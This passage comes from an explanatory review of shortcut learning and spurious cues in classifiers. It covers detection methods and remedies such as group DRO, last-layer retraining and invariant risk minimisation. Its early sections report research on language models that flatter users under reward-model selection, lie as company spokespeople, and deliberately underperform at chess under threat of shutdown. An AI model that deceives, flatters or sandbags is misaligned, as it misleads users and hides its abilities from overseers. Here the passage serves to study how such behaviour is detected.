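where $S_{(k)}$ is the highest of the $k$ scores. If $\eta$ rises with the score, choosing among more answers makes the fault more likely. For example, suppose 30 per cent of answers are flattering and the reward model always ranks those above the rest. The best of four answers is then flattering unless all four are free of flattery, so the share rises to $1-0.7^4$, or 76 per cent.

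The measured effect was far smaller. Africa and Mani used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to select among answers from models they had taught to agree with users, then fine-tuned the models on the selected answers. Agreement with wrong answers rose by 1.5 percentage points on average and fell in only 2 of 20 runs. When they instead fine-tuned the models on a single answer per question, with no selection, agreement with wrong answers fell by 0.7 points on average.

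This suggests that the reward model slightly favoured agreement, or at least didn't correct it. It isn't direct evidence that the model learned the wrong cue, because the researchers don't report how it scored answers that agreed with a mistaken user against answers that corrected one. The two procedures also generated their answers in different ways, which could explain part of the small difference.

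### Lie detectors that learn the setting

A classifier that could tell when a language model is lying would help the model's developers find faults that its answers conceal. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to train one in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They first asked a model a question in a neutral way, then asked it again under some kind of pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the case as a candidate lie, which another language model, GPT-5, then judged using the full background information.

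The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some, the model played a spokesperson for a company with something to hide. In others, it pretended to be bad at chess or agreed with a user's mistaken opinion.

The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half of the lie types, with as many truths as lies, then tested it on both halves. On the types it had trained on, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more kinds of lie in the training set closed the gap.

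The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. One trained on models that denied they could handle pictures made of text characters also worked well on models that played chess badly on purpose, and both settings involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on false statements of fact did not carry over to role-play, although Hopkins and colleagues had labelled both as lies.

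Their own examples show how this could happen. The opening instructions in a truthful chess transcript describe a strong player, while in the matching lie the model is warned that it will be shut down if it plays too well. A detector could tell the two apart from the instructions alone, without detecting whether the chosen move was an honest attempt. If many of the truths and lies differ in this way, the dataset breaks the assumption that positives and negatives come from the same source, just as the COVID-19 images did.

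The labels are a separate problem. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the original labels, and 46 per cent in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when told they wrote it. The original labels for agreement with users counted any change of answer in the user's favour as deception. But models sometimes change their answers at random, in both directions, so many of the changes labelled as deception were due to chance.

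Lies are harder to label in role-play. A model told to play a spokesperson who denies a product fault may be lying, or it may be performing the part. If it is performing, the label "lie" marks a change of context, and a detector that learns to recognise such changes has learned the labels correctly. GPT-5's judgements don't fully settle such cases. Its agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, on samples of at most ten transcripts per category.

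Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning, by answering questions about the transcripts. The transcripts must therefore contain enough information to recover the labels across different settings. This counts against the objection that the detectors had no common cue to find because "lie" here covers several unrelated kinds of behaviour. Part of Qwen's high score may reflect similar judgements by two language models, since GPT-5 made the labels. Gemma 3's largest version scored between 0.46 and 0.80 under the same conditions, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question.

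The best prompted model was far larger than the fine-tuned ones, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning larger models gave inconclusive results, partly because there was so little left to improve. The researchers also adjusted only a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, and they tested artificial situations rather than lies that arose in ordinary use.

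### Cues from collection and cues from labelling

The COVID-19 networks learned the wrong cue because people had collected the images in a way that let an image's source predict its label, even though nearly all the labels may have been correct. In the ambiance and divisor cases, the researchers created the same fault deliberately by choosing which examples to leave out. The word rule in MNLI also comes from how the data was collected. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any set of sentence pairs written by online workers would favour the rule, because these workers rarely write the awkward pairs that contradict it.

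Careful collection can prevent some cues of this kind. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. It tested only those two properties, so it would not have detected differences in side markers or the position of the collarbones.

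Labelling faults are harder to detect with new data. If the label "lie" actually marks a change of context, a detector that responds to the context will still score well on a test set labelled by the same method. The same applies to a reward model if the people who compare answers consistently favour agreement. Someone has to check the labels themselves, as Hopkins and colleagues did when they had GPT-5 judge each transcript again.

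The pneumonia and lie-detector datasets have both kinds of fault, and correcting one would not fix the other. If Mount Sinai had applied the NIH's stricter standard for pneumonia, its patients would probably still have been sicker, and its images would still have been easy to recognise. Perfect labels for the chess transcripts would not have stopped a detector from relying on the threat in the instructions.

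## How to find out which cue a classifier uses

When a spurious cue comes from the way people collected a dataset, it is present in the held-out part too. Let $g$ be a rule that uses the spurious cue, $h$ the rule the makers want, and $d$ the share of inputs from this source on which the two rules give different answers. Then

$$|\text{accuracy}(g)-\text{accuracy}(h)|\le d,$$

because on every other input both rules are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on one input in 200, their accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, list held-out sets from the same source among the reasons why the problem goes unnoticed. A test on another dataset may reveal a drop in accuracy, as it did for the car classifiers, but the drop alone doesn't identify the cue.

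### Accuracy by group

If somebody suspects a cue and can label it in the test data, the easiest check is to compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue. For a face classifier that is right on 950 of 1,000 test pictures, this means computing accuracy for faces with the cue, faces without it, non-faces with the cue and non-faces without it.

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
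|---|---|---|---|
| Face, indoors | 470 | 468 | 99.6% |
| Face, outdoors | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Not a face, indoors | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Not a face, outdoors | 470 | 468 | 99.6% |

The classifier is 95 per cent accurate overall, but it misses nine in ten outdoor faces. It also accepts half of the indoor non-faces and almost none of the outdoor ones. Reliance on the setting explains both patterns. If outdoor faces were smaller and harder to see, that could explain the misses, but not the difference between indoor and outdoor non-faces.

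In practice, a classifier can be much less accurate on some groups of examples than it is on average. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to recognise toxic comments. It was 92.6 per cent accurate on average, but only 59.0 per cent accurate on the worst of 16 groups, each combining a label with a demographic group mentioned in the comment.

The check becomes unreliable when a group is small. Four correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 3 to 24 per cent, and one out of five is compatible with under 1 to about 72 per cent. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* deliberately used small datasets with strong spurious correlations, and found too few examples in the rare groups to choose reliably between classifiers.

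### Conflicting cues and edited inputs

When the test data contain too few exceptions, researchers can build inputs in which the cues disagree, as they did with the stars in the wrong corners, the cat with elephant skin and the sentence pairs in HANS. Such a test also needs inputs in which the cues agree. Without them, a model that always output "no" would have scored perfectly on HANS.

An edit that adds or removes only the suspected cue gives more direct evidence, since everything else in the input stays the same. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. Let $f(x)$ be the category a network gives to a picture $x$ without the cue, $x+c$ the same picture with the cue added, and $j$ the category the cue accompanied in training. The score is

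$$P\big(f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big),$$

the probability that adding the cue changes the answer to $j$. They counted a network as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and category they tested.

This score misses weaker effects. If two dark spots raise a detector's estimated probability of a face from 0.02 to 0.30, its answer stays "not a face". *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) instead counts the test examples for which the cue raises the probability by more than a chosen amount. By this measure, networks learned a planted cue when as few as one to three of at least 50,000 training examples contained it. A held-out set would probably contain no examples of a cue this rare.

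An edit can also disturb something besides the cue, so DeGrave and colleagues compared swapping X-ray markers with swapping random patches. Some cues, such as a patient's sex, can't be cut out of a picture. For these, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses a second classifier trained to recognise the suspected attribute, and checks whether the two classifiers rank image regions in a similar order of importance. Agreement is weaker evidence than a successful edit, because two classifiers can use different features in the same region.

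All these tests require somebody to name the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that choosing what to alter generally takes expertise in the subject, so the tests don't carry over easily from one task to another.

### Maps of what drove a decision

An explanation map marks the pixels or words that contributed most to one decision, and can be drawn without a suspect. One way to make a map is to cover parts of the input and record how the output changes, much as Rowley and colleagues did with noise. Another is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the share of the output already assigned to $j$, then unit $i$ receives

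$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k}z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

A unit with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The procedure continues down to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original output.

The *Reproducibility study* applies this to a smile classifier trained on celebrity photographs. Every photograph had a watermark, which was usually bolder if the person was smiling. The maps clearly highlighted the watermark. For one unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark counted against it.

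A classifier may use a spurious cue even when a few of its maps look sensible, because the pictures behind those maps may not contain the cue. Spectral relevance analysis therefore makes maps for many pictures and groups similar maps together. For a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, this produced two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. The method did less well when the cues were complex or when very few examples lacked the usual cue, which are also the cases where people most need help.

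It is also hard to know what a normal map looks like. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) compared two networks trained in the same way on data without a planted cue and found that their maps differed. Maps from networks trained with a planted cue differed more, but detecting this requires a clean network to compare against, and someone who has a clean network would presumably use it instead of the suspect one.

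### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone find a wrong cue without knowing what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one category of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They then examined saliency maps, rankings of the most influential training examples, and concept activation, which measures how strongly a named concept affects the output.

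The maps highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the method, and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks. For dog photographs, the two ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

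They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw one but didn't know about the cue. The explanations made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among people told about possible cues, only those using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2.

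Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. Using simple pictures of shapes, they trained 100 networks that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, for each of three cues. They then trained another classifier to identify from a network's explanations whether it relied on the cue, and tested it on 60 networks not used in its training. Its accuracy ranged from 57 to 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With explanations from one of the two picture sets, it reached at least 98 per cent, even on pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the category associated with it, where a person would see nothing unusual.

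But this classifier had trained on 70 networks that relied on the same cue. The experiment is good evidence that the information exists, but a developer who doesn't know the cue has no such examples to learn from. *When more precision is worse* (2026) also gives some support to the finding about people, since its participants didn't seem to care whether an explanation indicated that an AI system had used the background in its decisions.

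### Single neurons and internal concepts

Other methods look for the cue inside the network. *Deephys* (2023) measures a neuron's average response to each category, once on data like the training set and once on data from elsewhere. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists, the neuron's spurious score is

$$1-|\rho|.$$

If a neuron responds to water in photographs of many bird species, and other species are on the water in the second collection, the neuron's ranking of the species changes and the score rises. However, because the score uses the absolute value of $\rho$, a complete reversal scores zero, the same as no change. With only two categories, $\rho$ is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so the score would be useless for a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds.

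A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to examine. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks only partially separate spurious features from other features, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) therefore searches for directions, or patterns of activity across many neurons, without needing labels for the cue. Suppressing the directions it found substantially raised worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds and celebrities, which suggests that the networks had been using those directions.

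*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces which of a network's internal concepts feed into which others. It flags a concept if the network relies on it to recognize a category but the two rarely occur together in unbiased data, and gives "freight car" and "hummingbird" as example categories. The search is automatic, but the definition only works if somebody can tell which data are unbiased.

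### Putting decisive sounds into words

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for turning many separate explanations into a short, readable list of concepts. The program divides a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, masks different combinations of them, and estimates how much each segment affects the classifier's output. It keeps roughly the most important tenth of the segments and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains, and a language model extracts recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per category. A concept stays on the list if at least three of the six models support it.

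To test the method, the researchers paired each of five target sounds with another that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained two classifiers, one on recordings of the target with the accompanying sound and one on recordings of the target without it. The table shows the scores of the classifiers trained with the accompanying sound. Each score is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for all other sounds.

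| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None, correctly |

The non-target recordings are the same in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the target recordings. For liquids, recall therefore fell by about 54 percentage points when nobody was speaking. The first four drops are statistically significant, and the method identified the shortcut in three of those four cases. It identified the target for all five classifiers trained without the accompanying sound.

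The bird result is ambiguous because the classifier trained without wind also did better on windy recordings (0.845 against 0.762), which may have been easier. A person also has to interpret the list. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, it included "beep" and "explosion", which the researchers attribute to abruptly cut music and to the noise of the applause itself.

### From a correlation to a cue the model uses

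For text, UNMASK starts with correlations in the training data and then tests which of them a classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o batches of sentence pairs from MNLI without their labels and asked for superficial patterns, each written as a small program that returns yes or no. After faulty and duplicate suggestions were removed, 172 of the 625 remained. The system kept ten that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

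It then applied two tests to each classifier. The first checked whether the classifier chose the wrong label unusually often on sentence pairs where the pattern pointed to that label. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained model. For the second test, GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, another language model checked the label, and the system measured how far the probability of the label associated with the pattern fell. Nine patterns passed this test for BERT, but only six for RoBERTa. A classifier can therefore make the mistakes a pattern predicts without depending on that pattern, perhaps because it uses something that often occurs with the pattern.

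The table shows four of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
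| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the strongest correlation of the ten. Its failure is doubtful evidence that neither model uses it, though Ravuru and Srivastava take it as a sign of that. The average fall was larger than for the pattern above it, and by their calculation a test with so few pairs had only a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence that a classifier need not use a correlation in its data, because both models were trained on the same examples and tested on the same edits.

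Film reviews gave a similar result. The system found lists of words such as "superb" and "terrible" that were strongly correlated with the label, but none of the 13 lists it could test had a significant effect on BERT's answers. BERT may still use such words, because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment and the remaining text could still convey it.

People checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label. But the edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect of any one pattern may be too large. The system also can't find cues that nobody can write as yes-or-no rules, such as a topic or a style of writing.

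For toxic comments, it found words for six of the eight demographic groups annotated in the dataset, without using the annotations. But removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what the label "toxic" is meant to cover, so people still have to decide whether BERT's reliance on them is a fault.

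## How data and training can be changed to favour the intended cue

A remedy for a known spurious cue has to supply information that the original examples lacked. The best-tested remedies use group labels, which record each example's category and the value of its spurious cue. Others need only data from several sources, or some unlabelled pictures in which the spurious and intended cues conflict.

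### The Waterbirds benchmark

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset, which many later studies use to compare remedies. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labelled waterbirds, and all other species landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans or lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The training set has 4,795 pictures.

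| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that looks only at the background classifies 95 per cent of the training pictures correctly. In the test set, and in the validation set used to choose training settings, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The average accuracy still weights the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set, so a classifier that uses the background scores well.

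Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent.

### Balancing and reweighting the groups

The simplest way to use group labels is to discard pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures per group, or 224 in total. Even so, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 per cent for this method.

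Reweighting keeps all the pictures but gives the rare ones more weight. To give the groups equal influence, each waterbird on land must count 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect by drawing training pictures from each group equally often and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent.

Giving each group equal influence on training doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction, reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, from 66.4 to 64.8 per cent. The researchers think reweighting overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

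### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the emphasis during training. It looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm gives every group an importance. After each example it raises the importance of that example's group, by more if the loss was high, and rescales all the importances to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's importance.

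Like reweighting, group DRO does little once a large network fits every training example, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero too. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 41.1 per cent on the hair-colour task in CelebA, where ordinary training had the same result.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights much more heavily. With the heavier penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on CelebA, while that of ordinary training fell to 21.3 and 37.8 per cent. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss leads it to misclassify the rare ones.

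Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. After a wider search over settings, the best result was 91.4 per cent worst-group accuracy and 93.5 per cent average accuracy.

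The group labels need not describe the cue exactly. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the person's sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, about twice the figure for ordinary training with the same penalty. But lipstick is a good substitute for sex in celebrity photographs, and choosing it required someone to suspect that sex mattered.

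### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds the errors come mainly from these weights. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version without waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on ordinary test pictures, but 94 per cent when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network therefore had features that distinguish the birds, although the background usually outweighed them. Some of these features may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird.

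One remedy keeps a trained classifier's earlier layers unchanged and replaces the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from each group. This set came from the validation pictures, so the training pictures needed no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers have lost. The researchers also used pictures like Shah and colleagues', with a digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could still recognise the vehicle accurately when the digit matched the label in 99 per cent of training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them. Retraining the last layer only partly reduced the preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose from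 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for a network trained from the start on pictures with altered textures.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of rare to common groups separately in each stage of training, and found that retraining the last layer brought a significant gain only when the data in the second stage were better balanced than in the first. Some researchers had reported that retraining helps even when the new data are as unbalanced as the old, but part of the earlier success on Waterbirds came from using its validation set, which is more balanced than its training set. The gain therefore comes mainly from information about the groups, and retraining the last layer is a way of using that information that takes little compute.

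### Fewer group labels, and wrong category labels

Several methods try to avoid the need for group labels in the training set by treating a first network's mistakes as likely counterexamples and giving them more weight in a second round of training, much as face detectors were trained on hard negatives. One such method, Just Train Twice, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 83.8 per cent on Waterbirds in a comparison from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

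A network also has a high loss on mislabelled examples, so reweighting by loss can favour them. When Jo and colleagues mislabelled 30 per cent of the training pictures, a method that reweights examples by their loss before retraining the last layer fell from 88.3 to 52.9 per cent. Group DRO fell from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent, despite having group labels for every picture. This may be partly because of the group sizes. If the groups follow the wrong labels, the "waterbirds on land" group contains about 1,050 landbirds and only about 39 real waterbirds.

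Jo and colleagues avoid using the loss to choose examples. They take validation pictures from the rare groups as a reference and calculate the cheapest way to turn the training set into this reference. The cost of turning one picture into another depends on how different their features are, and the calculation matches only pictures with the same label. Each training picture receives a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that picture counted for more. Its weight in training is proportional to

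$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. On average, waterbirds on land received about 33 times the weight of landbirds on land. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird tends to receive little weight, because it doesn't resemble the waterbirds in the reference. With 30 per cent wrong labels, worst-group accuracy was still 85.3 per cent. The method depends on a correctly labelled validation set that represents the groups, and how it would perform with a whole group missing remains open.

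The table compares results on Waterbirds with the original labels. All the methods, including ordinary training, used the validation set to choose settings.

| Method | Pictures with group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation | 97.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Training and validation | 95.1% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
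| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| New last layer | Validation | 94.2% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Weights from a reference set | Validation | 92.7% | 90.9% | Jo and colleagues |

The best scores on Waterbirds have hardly moved since 2022. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 92.3 per cent for retraining the last layer and 91.6 per cent for group DRO. Some of the birds in the dataset are mislabelled, so differences of a point or two mean little. Recent work has made more progress in reducing the information a method needs and in tolerating wrong labels.

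### Learning from several environments

To use group labels, somebody must first identify the spurious cue. Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead requires data from several environments, such as different hospitals, where the strength of the correlation between the spurious cue and the label varies. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the method looks for features that predict the label consistently across environments.

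Let $\Phi$ turn an input into features, let $w$ be a classifier that uses those features, and let $R_e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The features must allow a single classifier to be the best possible in every environment. Suppose the background matches the label in 90 per cent of pictures from one environment and 80 per cent from another. The background then gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the matching label in the first environment, but only 4 to 1 in the second. No single classifier can give the background the right weight in both, so the constraint rules it out as a feature.

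The constraint is hard to impose on a network, so the practical version adds a penalty if scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tested it on coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label better than shape in the training data, but its correlation with the label was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training scored about 17 per cent on the test and the new method about 67 per cent. The best possible score from shape alone was 75 per cent, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

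A small example proves that the method can still choose a spurious cue. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let every cue contain independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The intended cue $x$ averages $y$ everywhere. There are two spurious cues, background $b$ and tint $c$:

| Environment | Average of $b$ | Average of $c$ | Average of $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | $3y$ | $y$ | $4y$ |
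| Training 2 | $y$ | $3y$ | $4y$ |
| In use | $-2y$ | $-2y$ | $-4y$ |

Each spurious cue changes between the training environments, but their sum doesn't. The best classifier based on $x$ and $b+c$ is therefore the same in both, namely the sign of

$$2x+4(b+c).$$

It satisfies the constraint and is right 99.9 per cent of the time in training, compared with 84 per cent for the intended cue alone, so the method selects it over the intended cue. When both spurious cues reverse in use, its accuracy falls to 1 per cent.

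A third training environment with a different sum would rule out this classifier. In general, each environment imposes one equation on the weights of the spurious cues, and the equations usually have a solution unless there are more environments than cues. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They also showed that, with nonlinear features, a classifier can almost satisfy the constraint and still behave like an ordinary one in environments unlike those it trained on.

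Practical tests have been discouraging too. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it and several rivals with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven benchmarks. None was clearly better than ordinary training on average. Large networks may add another difficulty, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any environment, so the practical penalty almost vanishes, as the worst-group loss does.

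### When the labelled examples never disagree

All these remedies need some labelled data in which the correlation varies. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that, on Waterbirds without any counterexamples, worst-group accuracy falls from 64.9 to 46.4 per cent for ordinary training and from 79.1 to 61.5 per cent for LfF, a method that looks for counterexamples by itself. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) attributes such failures to the assumption, made by some methods, that counterexamples exist.

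HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, deliberately makes two cues match in its labelled pictures. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it, and every other face has SAD. A second, unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling ones marked HAPPY. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told in which unlabelled pictures the two conflict.

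Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company, argues that an AI system must be able to extend its concepts safely to situations it wasn't trained on. For example, if a system has only dealt with adults, its training may not determine what its goal means when it encounters a child. He wants the system to detect this, work out the possible extensions of the concept, and ask a person to choose one. The answer would then correct the system's goal as well as its treatment of that case.

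Lee, Yao and Finn proposed a method of this kind in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). It trains one network with several last layers, so that each gives its own rule $f_k$. Every rule must fit the labelled pictures, but a penalty discourages the rules from giving related answers on the unlabelled ones:

$$\sum_k L(f_k)+\lambda\sum_{j<k}I(f_j;f_k).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled pictures and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when one rule's answer doesn't help predict the other's. A further term keeps a rule from putting nearly everything in one category. A person then labels a few pictures on which the rules disagree, and the method keeps the rule that best fits those labels. Training several networks without the penalty would be less useful, because they tend to share mistakes, as Rowley's two did.

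The penalty works best when the two cues are unrelated in the unlabelled set. If each cue is evenly split, their mutual information is zero when expression and word conflict in half of the pictures, but 0.53 bits out of a possible 1 when they conflict in only 10 per cent. In the second case, the method penalises the pair of rules it should find.

HappyFaces scores the two classifiers by their average accuracy on a set of pictures, half of which have conflicting cues. If both classifiers learned the word, the score would be 75 per cent, because they would get every word and half of the expressions right. Aligned AI reported that its method, unpublished at the time, scored 92.5 per cent when 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures had conflicting cues.

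One objection is that designers can build in their own knowledge of the cues. Someone who knows that the word is at the bottom of the picture could train one classifier on the lower half and another on the upper half. This would be cheating on a benchmark, but good engineering in a product. Aligned AI replied that it intended HappyFaces as a toy version of a tool for catching unexpected ambiguities after engineers have used what they know.

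Less obviously, the method also assumes that there are exactly two rules to find. The labelled pictures fit "smiling" and "marked HAPPY", but they also fit "smiling and marked HAPPY" and "smiling or marked HAPPY". If a person labels a smiling face marked SAD as happy, both "smiling" and "smiling or marked HAPPY" remain possible. A label for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY would settle which is right, but an algorithm that had considered only the first two rules would already be down to one and would not request another label. Real pictures have many more cues, and a person can choose only among the rules the method has found.

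### Large pretrained models

Training on hundreds of millions of varied pictures might supply the missing counterexamples without anyone having to name the cue. Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested this in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* with CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Both matched the Waterbirds pictures with written descriptions, without training on the collection. CLIP's average accuracy was 74.5 per cent and its worst-group accuracy 51.3 per cent. SigLIP 2 did no better, at 72.4 and 50.9 per cent.

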